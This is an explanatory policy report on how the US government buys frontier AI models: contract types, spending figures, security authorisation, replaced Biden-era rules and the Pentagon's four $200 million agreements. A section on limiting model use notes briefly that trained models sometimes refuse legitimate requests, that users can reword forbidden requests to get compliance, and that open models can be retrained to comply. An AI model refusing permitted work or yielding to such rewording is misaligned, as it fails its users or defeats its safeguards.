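# US government contracts with frontier AI companies under the second Trump administration

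## How the US government buys AI

Since January 2025, US federal agencies have signed agreements with frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (part of SpaceX since 2026). Over the same period, President Trump's second administration replaced earlier federal rules on AI safety and began using contract terms to impose its own demands on suppliers. Its main demand is that the government be allowed to use a model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two of its restrictions, and in February 2026 the administration moved to exclude the company from federal work.

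The dispute gave new weight to the old question of whether government money, and the threat of losing it, change what a supplier builds, permits and says. For AI companies, the answer depends partly on how the government buys from them. An agreement with a headline value of $200 million may commit the government to spending very little, and a company's power to restrict how its product is used varies with the kind of agreement it signed.

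### Who decides

Congress controls agencies' spending by granting them "budget authority", which allows them to enter into financial obligations, according to GAO (the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency). For fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI, including uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels. Of that, $200 million was specifically for "AI and automation", according to MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*.

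The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes the general rules for spending on AI, in memoranda that bind agencies. In April 2025, OMB's director issued the current purchasing instructions, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), to the heads of all executive departments. As the National Law Review points out, they exempt AI that forms part of a national security system. This legal category includes classified military and intelligence systems, for which the Pentagon largely sets its own terms.

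The General Services Administration (GSA) handles pricing for civilian agencies. Agencies used to negotiate separately for the same software. Under a programme called OneGov, GSA now uses the government's combined technology spending, more than $100 billion a year, "to negotiate as one buyer".

The military's main buyer of frontier models is the Super Intelligence Office, known until November 2026 as the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The Pentagon formed it in late 2021 from several older data and AI units, and in August 2025 placed it under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. It was renamed after Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Existing programmes and partnerships continue, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, but less information about the office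 is now public. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found only two officials listed on its redesigned website, and Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI platform for command and intelligence.

### The purchasing instruments

Most Pentagon buying follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for contracts. Its standard clauses let the government order changes to the work or end a contract simply because it no longer wants it. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026) explains that a supplier who believes the government has broken the contract must normally keep working and pursue a claim afterwards, usually for money. Officials also grade each supplier's performance at least once a year, and these grades are consulted when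 new work is awarded. Trope, in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, suggests that the duty to keep working and the performance grades both weighed on Google during Project Maven, an earlier Pentagon programme for recognising objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees demanded that Google cancel the work. Google finished the contract, which it probably had no right to cancel, and then did not seek the follow-on contract.

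An other transaction agreement sits outside that rulebook. Congress first let the Pentagon use the device in 1989, for research projects at its agency DARPA, and later extended the authority to the whole department and to prototypes and production. The two sides start from what GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) describes as a "blank sheet of paper" and negotiate every term, including how to settle disputes. Spending laws still apply, but the statute that gives ordinary contractors a route for claims does not. To use the device for a prototype the Pentagon must meet at least one of four conditions:

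- at least one nontraditional defence contractor or nonprofit research institution takes part;
- all significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors;
- government and industry share the cost in a specified way;
- a senior procurement official approves the deal because of exceptional circumstances.

"Nontraditional" does not mean small. GAO's list of the largest recipients puts Microsoft in that category.

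These agreements have become a major channel for defence money. GAO counted $1.8 billion spent through them in fiscal 2016 and over $18 billion in fiscal 2024, and in March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made them the default for one of the Pentagon's main routes for acquiring software. They attract firms that would otherwise avoid federal paperwork, but they allow less oversight of what the government pays. An agreement can also be worth more to a company than its first payment, because if the Pentagon awarded the prototype by competition and the prototype succeeds, it can give the same company the production work without another competition.

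A GSA schedule price is like a price in a catalogue. GSA checks suppliers and sets prices and terms in long-term contracts, and agencies then place orders, often through a reseller. No agency owes the supplier anything until it places an order. The best-known AI example is ChatGPT at $1 per agency, which GSA (2025) announced in August 2025.

The government can also obtain a model without a contract with the company that trained it. A cloud provider may offer the model on its own service, or an integrator, a firm that combines other firms' products into a working system, may build it into a larger platform. Anthropic took this approach early, forming a partnership in November 2024 with Amazon Web Services and Palantir, the data company that built the Maven Smart System, to bring its Claude models into secure government environments. The terms that govern a soldier's use of the model may then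 be set in a commercial agreement between Palantir and Anthropic, to which the Pentagon is not a party. Tillipman stresses that a developer in this position has different rights and less direct leverage than one with its own government contract. From July 2025, Anthropic also had a prototype agreement directly with the Pentagon.

### Ceilings and obligations

Most of these deals involve two very different sums. The ceiling is the most the government may pay under the agreement, and the obligation is the amount it has legally committed so far. Under the Antideficiency Act, officials may not commit money that Congress has not appropriated unless another law allows it, according to OMB and Treasury's *Element: Obligation*.

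Suppose an agency signs a two-year prototype agreement with an invented company, Acme AI, with a ceiling of $200 million. On the day of signing, it orders a $2 million trial of Acme's model on aircraft maintenance records. A newspaper that reported a "$200 million contract" that day would be quoting the ceiling correctly, but the agency would have obligated only $2 million. After the trial, the agency may order another for $30 million, if it has the funds, which would bring total obligations to $32 million. If it orders nothing more, the agreement lapses with the agency having paid Acme $2 million and never having owed it the other $198 million.

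The real figures are almost identical. In the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025*, the Pentagon announced an agreement with OpenAI valued at $200,000,000 and obligated $1,999,998. Breaking Defense (2025) thought at the time that this deal, with its one-year timetable, stood in contrast to the many Pentagon technology contracts that advertise huge sums over many years and guarantee only a sliver. It has since come to look like one of them. On March 31, 2026 the obligation still stood at $2.0 million and the end date had moved to June 2027, according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal contract record. That record also puts the potential value at about $2 million, so the public sources do not even agree on the ceiling. Meanwhile US Cyber Command, a separate military buyer, had signed its own agreement with OpenAI in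 October 2025 for $3.5 million and obligated all of it, as HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001* shows. On these records the obscure deal committed more money than the famous one. (Classified orders might not appear in either.)

### Security authorisation

Even with a signed agreement, a model cannot run on a government network until an official accepts the security risk. For commercial cloud services, civilian agencies use FedRAMP, a GSA programme that reviews a service's security once so that many agencies can rely on the result. Under a law passed in late 2022, agencies are supposed to lean towards accepting an existing FedRAMP authorisation, but they may still ask for more, according to Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025).

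In August 2025 the council of federal chief information officers asked FedRAMP to review chatbots for federal workers first. To qualify, a supplier must, among other things, keep agency data separate, be on the GSA schedule, be able to meet the security standard within two months, and either show demand from five large agencies or obtain the council's recommendation. A company with Google's sales staff can meet these requirements more easily than a start-up can, and a low price on the GSA schedule helps create the required demand.

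The Pentagon grades its cloud environments by impact level. Level 5 covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Level 6 covers secret material, and the Pentagon currently uses level 7 for more highly classified work. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) runs GenAI.mil, a chatbot site for all military and civilian staff. The site offers Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok at level 5 and above.

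At the higher levels, authorisation has affected who could sell more than price or quality has. Claude was for some time one of the few frontier models in classified settings, largely because Palantir's platform was already there, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have a similar advantage because they own the secure computing environments in which other companies' models run. But the Pentagon can change how quickly companies enter when it wants to. In a January 2026 speech published by the War Department, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth described security authorisation as one of several barriers to AI and announced a team with power to waive any requirement that is not in statute. By May the Pentagon had cleared eight companies for levels 6 and 7. A Pentagon official told the Los Angeles Times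 for *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) that some of the eight had active contracts while others were still waiting for one.

### Three ways to limit what a model does

A usage policy is the supplier's contractual list of things a customer may not do. When OpenAI announced its Pentagon pilot in June 2025, it said every use had to be consistent with its usage policies. Such a promise does not physically prevent a forbidden use. If the customer breaks it, the supplier must find out, which is hard on a classified network, and then complain, sue or withdraw the product. Tillipman objects to relying on contract terms because by then the forbidden use has already happened.

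Developers can train a model to decline certain requests, and it will keep this training wherever it runs. Anthropic has argued that safeguards belong in the model itself, according to CEPA's *The Battle Over AI Warfare and Surveillance*. But a trained model may refuse a legitimate request that resembles a forbidden one, and users can sometimes word a forbidden request so that the model complies. Customers who receive an open model, such as one from Nvidia's Nemotron family, can also retrain it to comply.

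Technical filters are separate programs, often smaller AI models called classifiers, that inspect requests to the main model and its answers, and block some of them. Fortune's *OpenAI in talks with Pentagon after Anthropic blowup* (2026) reports that the Pentagon agreed in February 2026 to let OpenAI build its own layered "safety stack" of such filters. OpenAI has said that its models will run only in the cloud, that it can update the classifiers, and that staff with security clearances will monitor the system. Tillipman thinks this may be the most meaningful protection available, because a filter can act before the harm occurs. The protection lasts only as long as the company controls the servers or the customer tolerates the filter. If the contract also allows any lawful use, a filter that blocks a lawful request puts the two terms in conflict. The full agreement might settle which takes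 precedence, but OpenAI has not published it.

### How a buyer might influence a supplier

Revenue is the most obvious way for the government to influence AI companies, since a company that depends on government orders has reason to build what the government rewards. Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) that tender requirements steer research spending long before a product exists. She adds that companies will not pay to develop the qualities buyers want unless buyers reward them consistently. Allenhöfer describes what procurement could do and offers no measurements. Her argument also fits a weapons maker with a few state customers better than a company that sells chatbots worldwide. A $2 million obligation gives the government little influence over OpenAI, but the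 hope of later production contracts might give it more.

Contract terms can influence an AI company even when the contract is small, because the company must accept them or lose the deal. If the company sells the same model to everyone, a term about which requests the model refuses could also change what the public gets. A company can limit the change to government users by making a separate version for them, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov in June 2025.

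The threat of exclusion can influence a company's competitors even if they have no government revenue at stake, because they can see what happens to that company. The government can formally designate a supplier a supply chain risk, which lets it bar the supplier's products from certain federal systems and contracts. Companies that refused military work have not always risked exclusion. According to Trope, Google won business from the Navy, the Air Force and the CIA after declining further work on Maven.

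Close working relations are the hardest channel of influence to observe, because people who know each other can pass on what a customer would like without writing it into a contract. The same contacts let companies shape what the customer asks for. Cameron Stanley, who took over the Pentagon's AI office in January 2026, came from Amazon Web Services and had earlier led Project Maven. Hegseth announced the appointment at SpaceX's headquarters. Neither Stanley's background nor the choice of venue shows that anyone changed a decision.

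The government can also come to depend on a supplier. The Pentagon has long worried about "vendor lock", in which only the original maker can maintain or upgrade a system. In the 2000s, GAO documented weapons programmes with this problem, which arose because the services lacked rights to the technical data. Something similar may have happened with Claude. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders had come to rely on it so heavily that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using it, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement arrived. That reliance gave Anthropic some bargaining power, but it also gave the Pentagon a reason to find other suppliers. Michael told CNBC that the department wanted more of them after the dispute. An analysis from Fudan University argues that once several companies' models run on the same networks, no single company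 can do much to enforce its own usage limits, because the military can switch to another model.

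## The replacement of the Biden-era rules on government AI

Most of the Biden administration's rules on government AI applied to agencies rather than their suppliers. Before using a model for a serious purpose, an agency had to test it and assess its effects, and it had to keep people in charge of the model. The second Trump administration kept most of these requirements for civilian agencies, under a new name and with a later deadline. It ended a separate requirement that developers report their largest training runs. In June 2026 it also withdrew the rules for military and intelligence AI, which included a list of prohibited uses.

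### What the Biden administration left behind

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and part of it applied directly to AI companies. Under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, a company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the model from theft, and the results of its safety tests. The rest of the order was mostly instructions to agencies, including one that required OMB to set rules for the government's own use of AI.

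OMB issued the Biden-era rules in March 2024 in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called M-24-10. Crowell's *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI* (2024) notes that they covered only the risks from officials relying on AI output in a decision or action. OMB singled out "rights-impacting" AI, such as a system that helps decide who gets a loan, and "safety-impacting" AI, such as one that controls traffic signals. Agencies had to meet minimum practices for both by December 1, 2024. Agencies that needed more time had until mid-October to request an extension, according to Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy*. Every agency also had to appoint a chief AI officer and publish an inventory of its AI uses, according to Mintz's *OMB Issues Guidance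 to Federal Agencies on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

A companion memorandum on purchasing, M-24-18, followed in September 2024. It applied only to solicitations issued from late March 2025, so it governed new purchases for less than two weeks before OMB replaced it.

Neither memorandum covered national security systems. For these, Biden signed a separate national security memorandum, NSM-25, in October 2024. The detailed rules were in the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which barred agencies from using AI to:

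- profile, target or track people solely because they exercise constitutional rights such as free speech;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of ethnicity, sex, religion or a similar trait;
- infer a person's emotional state, except for a lawful and justified reason such as the health of consenting staff;
- infer religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone;
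- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration classification or entry to the country;
- circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI output without a warning to the reader;
- remove the human from steps critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

The prohibitions containing the word "unlawfully" added little, because the law already forbade those uses. Those on casualty estimates, immigration decisions and nuclear weapons lacked that qualifier, so they could rule out uses that were otherwise legal. For other risky uses, such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and train its operators. Chief AI officers could waive these requirements for up to a year at a time,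 and the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had to publish the number of waivers annually.

### New memoranda, similar duties

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. The revocation did not address what agencies had already done under the order, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains, so OMB's memoranda stayed in place. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which started a review of the inherited policies. On April 3, OMB replaced M-24-10 with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21). Vought's purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, replaced M-24-18 the same day.

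The White House described the two new memos as a fundamental shift in perspective and direction, according to Taft's *Office of Management and Budget Release AI Procurement and Acquisition*. MeriTalk thought they largely pursued the same goals as the Biden-era rules, and a comparison of the main duties mostly supports that view.

| Item | 2024 memoranda | 2025 memoranda |
|---|---|---|
| Uses with extra duties | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | One category, "high-impact" AI |
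| Deadline for minimum practices | December 1, 2024, with extensions | April 3, 2026 |
| Testing before use | Required | Required, except for limited pilots |
| Impact assessment | Required | Required |
| Notice to people harmed by a decision, and a way to opt out | Required for rights-impacting AI, with exceptions | No general requirement |
| Waivers | By the chief AI officer, in writing | By the chief AI officer, in writing |
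| Public inventory of uses | Annual | Annual |
| Chief AI officer | Required | Required |
| Vendor lock-in | Agencies to guard against it | Contracts to include terms against it |
| American products | No general preference | General preference, within the law |

AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, people's rights, access to housing or credit, health and safety, or critical infrastructure. The duties depend on how the AI is used, whichever model it is. Using a chatbot to tidy up meeting notes triggers no extra duties. If the same chatbot flags benefit claims as fraudulent and the agency acts mainly on those flags, OMB presumes that the use is high-impact, even if a person signs off on each decision. The agency must then test the system, complete an impact assessment, monitor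 the results, train its staff, provide human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate and give the public a way to comment.

OMB kept the requirements for testing, impact assessments, inventories and chief AI officers. It could not have repealed everything, because some requirements do not originate with OMB. The compliance plans that agencies must publish every two years until 2036 are based on the AI in Government Act of 2020, and the inventories go back to an executive order from Trump's first term. GAO counted 94 government-wide AI requirements in laws, executive orders and guidance as of July 2025.

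M-25-21 gave individuals fewer protections than M-24-10, which had required agencies to check rights-impacting AI for unfair effects on different groups, to notify people harmed by its decisions and, where practicable, to let them opt out. M-25-21 addresses discrimination mainly through the impact assessment. OMB also dropped voting infrastructure and emotion detection from the list of uses presumed to need extra care, although the general definition could still cover them.

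Pilots are also under looser rules. The 2024 framework for national security had encouraged agencies to use pilots as the final stage of testing. M-25-21 exempts a pilot from the minimum practices if it is of "limited scale and duration", the agency's chief AI officer certifies and tracks it, people can opt in or out where possible, and the agency applies the practices where practicable. OMB set no maximum number of users or months. Agencies often begin adopting a chatbot with a trial, so the exemption could cover a good deal of early use.

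The later deadline may have mattered more than any change in wording. The original deadline for documenting safeguards had passed four months before OMB rescinded M-24-10, and the new memorandum gave agencies another 365 days. During that year, an agency could run a high-impact system without documenting its safeguards and still not miss the deadline.

Both M-24-10 and its replacement, M-25-21, let chief AI officers waive a practice if following it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The National Law Review nevertheless lists the availability of waivers among the key differences between the two memoranda. M-25-21 does push other decisions down the hierarchy by requiring agencies to let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risk of an AI use, but only the chief AI officer can grant a waiver.

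M-25-22, which covers purchasing, is in some respects quite demanding of suppliers. Contracts must permanently bar a company from training its commercial models on an agency's non-public data without consent. Suppliers must give agencies the access and time to run their own tests, using data that the supplier should not be able to see. To reduce lock-in, Vought requires terms on issues such as moving data and models to another supplier, and suggests that agencies favour companies with public prices and no minimum spend or exclusive discounts. These terms became mandatory only for solicitations issued from the end of September 2025, after GSA had announced its $1 ChatGPT deal.

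The preference for American products probably makes little difference among frontier suppliers, since the main ones are already American. It could matter more for open models, where Chinese developers are strong competitors.

The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, went further on adoption. Agencies were to give frontier language models, and training in their use, to every employee whose work could benefit from them. GSA was to run a "procurement toolbox" that let agencies choose among several models. The plan also called for the government to contract only with developers whose models are free of "top-down ideological bias". Executive Order 14319 and OMB's M-26-04 turned this condition into contract terms.

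The administration argues that the old rules slowed agencies down and cost them money. When the White House (2025) announced the April memoranda, Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". The evidence is better for the complaint about procurement. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* reports that GAO's auditors found six main difficulties in buying AI, including slow traditional contracting. Testing and evaluation are also among the six, so safeguards may account for some of the trouble. But GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that agencies more than doubled their reported use of AI between 2023 and 2024, while the Biden rules were coming in. That growth makes it hard to believe that bureaucracy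 was holding adoption back very much before December 2024. It does not show that the rules were harmless, because the minimum practices were not due until that month.

### The end of the national security framework

Biden's national security memorandum remained in force for more than sixteen months after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. Trump rescinded the memorandum and "associated guidance" on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). That guidance almost certainly includes the framework that listed prohibited uses of AI, since the framework was written to carry out the memorandum.

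Trump gave officials 90 days to issue a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, which meant early September. It was to match M-25-21 as far as appropriate, so some of the lost testing and assessment duties could return. The government does not appear to have published the policy by early December 2026. (NSPM-11 also provides for a classified annex, which might contain further limits.)

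Until a new policy appears, the public limits are general. National security agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and they must respect the Constitution and privacy law. Unless another rule forbids it, an agency could follow these limits and still let a model make the final decision on someone's immigration classification, which the 2024 framework prohibited. A separate policy, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous weapons, and Trump also ordered an update to it.

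NSPM-11 is much more specific about suppliers, and is more concerned with limiting their power over agencies than with restricting what agencies can do with a model, as the Biden framework it replaced had done. Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which the military depends, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Officials must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, even if the company is only a subcontractor. They can grant exceptions for up to a year, for reasons such as operational need, and must report them to the White House.

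The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) accuses Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, of imposing "ideological mandates" and encouraging dependence on a single vendor. The worry about dependence was reasonable, because the military had few alternatives to Claude on classified networks. It is less clear that the memorandum was to blame, since it named no supplier. NSPM-11 repeats the accusation without evidence.

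In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, the privacy advocacy group EPIC makes the main case against the change. It objects that NSPM-11 invokes civil liberties but gives agencies little guidance on how to protect them, and that nothing replaces the old prohibited uses and minimum practices. That seems to describe the public text accurately. Deciding whether a new kind of surveillance is "unauthorized" may require a lawyer and leaves more room for disagreement than checking a proposed use against a list, which a commander can do fairly quickly.

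Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, instead interprets NSPM-11 and an executive order issued three days earlier as signs of a more cautious, "custodial" stance, after a period in which AI companies were relatively unrestricted. EPIC and Klare can both be right, because the administration was loosening the rules on its own use of AI while paying closer attention to what developers built.

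### From compulsory reports to voluntary testing

The developers' duty to report training runs and safety tests was based on Executive Order 14110 and ended when Trump revoked the order. In September 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the regulation when Trump took office.

Much of the government's work on voluntary testing continued under Trump. The AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body set up under Biden, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to new models before release. NSM-25 made it the main government contact for companies that wanted their models tested, according to MeriTalk's *White House Unveils AI Guidance for National Security, Bolstering AISI*. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and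 Innovation. He presented this as a break with regulation and censorship, and added foreign models and foreign rules to its concerns. But the centre remained the companies' main contact for voluntary testing, with an emphasis on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons.

The executive order of June 2, 2026 created a framework for assessing frontier models, according to *What Trump's Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean for GovCons* (DeCesare, 2026). FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption* reports that the government asks companies to submit advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Officials may learn more from testing a model directly than from a company's account of its own tests. Companies can refuse this request, whereas they could not legally refuse to report under Biden's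 order. How free a company feels to refuse may depend on its other business with the government.

### Whether agencies comply

Agencies had until September 30, 2025, to publish plans for complying with M-25-21, and the larger ones also had to publish an AI strategy. The trade publication FedScoop found roughly 20 plans and 14 strategies across 22 agencies.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document the minimum practices for each high-impact AI use or stop that use. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Labor Department, NASA, Veterans Affairs, the State Department, GSA and the Environmental Protection Agency had met the requirements. Others still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely.

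Some agencies had reclassified uses so that the requirements no longer applied. This can be proper, since an agency may find on closer inspection that officials barely rely on a tool, but it is also the easiest way to avoid the required work. When a use is on OMB's list of those presumed to be subject to the requirements, an official must justify the exception in writing to the chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary. These summaries and the published waivers would be the best sources for an outside review. FedScoop's survey relied largely on the agencies' own answers.

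The Department of Homeland Security has given itself more discretion than most agencies. Its revised AI directive lets the chief AI officer waive any of the department's own requirements, "including prohibited uses of AI at DHS", according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must document the reasons and cannot waive laws or government-wide policy. The directive still prohibits relying solely on AI output for an arrest, a search or the denial of a benefit, but the officer can now make exceptions. The directive also covers the department's national security systems, where NSPM-11 has removed the government-wide list that might otherwise have limited those exceptions.

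GAO's April 2026 audit found that agencies were failing to learn from one another about buying AI. A frontier company that sells to many agencies, however, knows what each of them agreed to. M-25-22 had provided for a shared online repository of contract language, prices and advice, but officials at four agencies told GAO that they were not prepared to contribute lessons because their own policies did not require them to collect any. Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026) notes that agencies had until December 29, 2025, to bring those policies into line with M-25-22.

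The Pentagon is harder to assess because it does not have to publish an inventory and its national security systems fall outside OMB's rules. In October 2026, GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. GAO compared the projects with a 2021 Pentagon memo that sets out six tenets for responsible AI. Officials treat the memo as important, but it does not have the force of a department instruction. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once in use.

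Ten projects are too few to support an estimate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The staffing figures are harder to dismiss. Officials told GAO that they would apply the tenets better with more access to people who understood the principles. In 2023, the Pentagon's responsible AI division, which helps manage training on the tenets, received authority to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, and GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

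## The Pentagon's four agreements of up to $200 million

The Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI a month later, each worth up to $200 million. It wanted the agreements to bring in the companies' own experts and produce "agentic" tools, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision. When it announced the July awards, CDAO (2025) noted that, separately from these agreements, it was supplying commercial models to combatant commands and headquarters staff through an Army service, and to others through platforms such as Maven.

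### How the Pentagon made the awards

All four deals are other transaction agreements for prototypes, on nearly identical terms. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists the three July awards with the same figures as OpenAI's June award. The Pentagon had obligated about $2 million to each company, for a total of just under $8 million, or about 1% of the possible $800 million. Google's announcement, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025), put the full sum in the headline and called it a ceiling only in the text.

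The Pentagon's notice names a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase LLC instead of xAI, so anyone who searches contract records for "xAI" will probably miss the award.

Sources differ on how long the agreements run. The Pentagon estimated in its notices that the work would end in July 2026, but Anthropic announced a two-year agreement. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, a copy of the federal record for Anthropic, and the AIQ Phase record in HigherGov's *HQ08832590015* both give an end date of July 14, 2027. The Pentagon's estimate may have covered only the work it had funded so far.

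The extent of competition is unclear. The records for OpenAI, Anthropic and AIQ Phase list the awards as competed, through a "program solicitation", but don't include the number of bidders or a link to an invitation to bid. CDAO said it had used its own purchasing authority, and presented the awards as evidence that the Pentagon could buy quickly. It did not explain how it chose the four companies. The classification matters because it can allow a company to get production work without another competition, even if CDAO added that company late.

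The public also cannot easily track spending under the agreements. USAspending, the government's main spending website, leaves out other transaction agreements, as Poulson explains in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*. Since February 2026, the main site for the underlying records has redirected visitors to another site, where some records require an account to view. In September 2025, DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon's 'uniquely troubling' deal with Musk-owned xAI* reported that no contract records for the four deals were online. HigherGov's copies of the records for Anthropic and AIQ Phase date from August 2025 and show only the initial $2 million for each.

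The more recent record for OpenAI, HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, still showed only about $2 million in March 2026, although the Pentagon had expanded OpenAI's work to classified networks in February. OpenAI may have absorbed the cost, or the Pentagon may have recorded the money elsewhere.

### What the agreements contain

The official announcements gave few details about the work. Many more came out in September 2026, after The Intercept sued for the contract documents with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and obtained more than 400 pages. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including "warfighting", automated decision-making, intelligence and logistics.

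Much of the rest resembles a consulting arrangement more than a software purchase. All four companies agreed to:

- give the Pentagon access to their best language models;
- comment on its strategies for adopting frontier AI;
- brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading;
- take part in tabletop exercises, in which officials and company staff work through an imagined situation;
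- forecast the risks of their own upcoming models, including how someone might exploit them.

In return, the companies could receive test datasets built around military tasks, briefings on operations and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for future AI adoption. Google also agreed to give seminars on responsible AI and to brief officials on how US adversaries use AI. Some of these briefings would be classified.

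A company might therefore learn which planning tasks the Pentagon hopes to automate next, adjust its model to suit them, and then advise the Pentagon on its strategy for adopting such models. Some of this is sensible, because a buyer that hides its plans will get products that do not fit them. But it also lets the four companies learn about future demand before their competitors do and helps them shape that demand.

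These provisions are probably better evidence of influence than the $2 million is, because they put into a contract the kind of exchange that usually happens informally. The agreements also call for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, so the Pentagon expected the models to change. It is unclear whether that meant only government versions or also the models the companies sell to everyone.

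Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI and war, told The Intercept that the contracts cast doubt on the limits some of the companies later claimed to have set. She said OpenAI and Anthropic talked of "firm red lines" on autonomous weapons long after they had signed contracts to build "autonomous systems" for the military. I think this reads too much into the phrase. An autonomous system can be a supply drone or a program that defends a network, and neither would cross a red line on weapons. "Warfighting" is similarly broad. In June 2025 an OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that the company's policies prohibited using its models to develop or use weapons (*'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*, 2025), but those policies could still allow planning and logistics. Goodfriend's claim that the companies were more closely involved in military AI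 than people had understood is more convincing.

In the contracts, the Pentagon justifies the risk forecasts by reasoning that frontier companies know best what is coming and can help it avoid surprises. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that a company has a conflict of interest when it reports on the risks of its own product. She thinks the forecasts published so far have had little evidence behind them and have favoured speculative dangers that suit the companies. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* describes a similar pattern across the defence technology industry, whose leaders are increasingly involved in testing and overseeing products they have a financial stake in. Developers' forecasts are still useful because outsiders know little about unreleased models, but they become a problem if the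 Pentagon has no independent assessment to compare them with.

By March 2026, the Pentagon was using Anthropic's technology under the pilot programme to analyse imagery and other intelligence, separately from Claude's role in Palantir's software, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a New York Times explainer. Information-sharing between the Pentagon and Anthropic evidently had limits. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know.

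The Pentagon heavily redacted many of the documents. The Pentagon added deliverables as the work expanded, but it blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. We therefore know more about what the companies promised in 2025 than about what they later built. The release also did not include the later agreements that put Google's and xAI's models on classified networks, and The Intercept was still waiting for those agreements.

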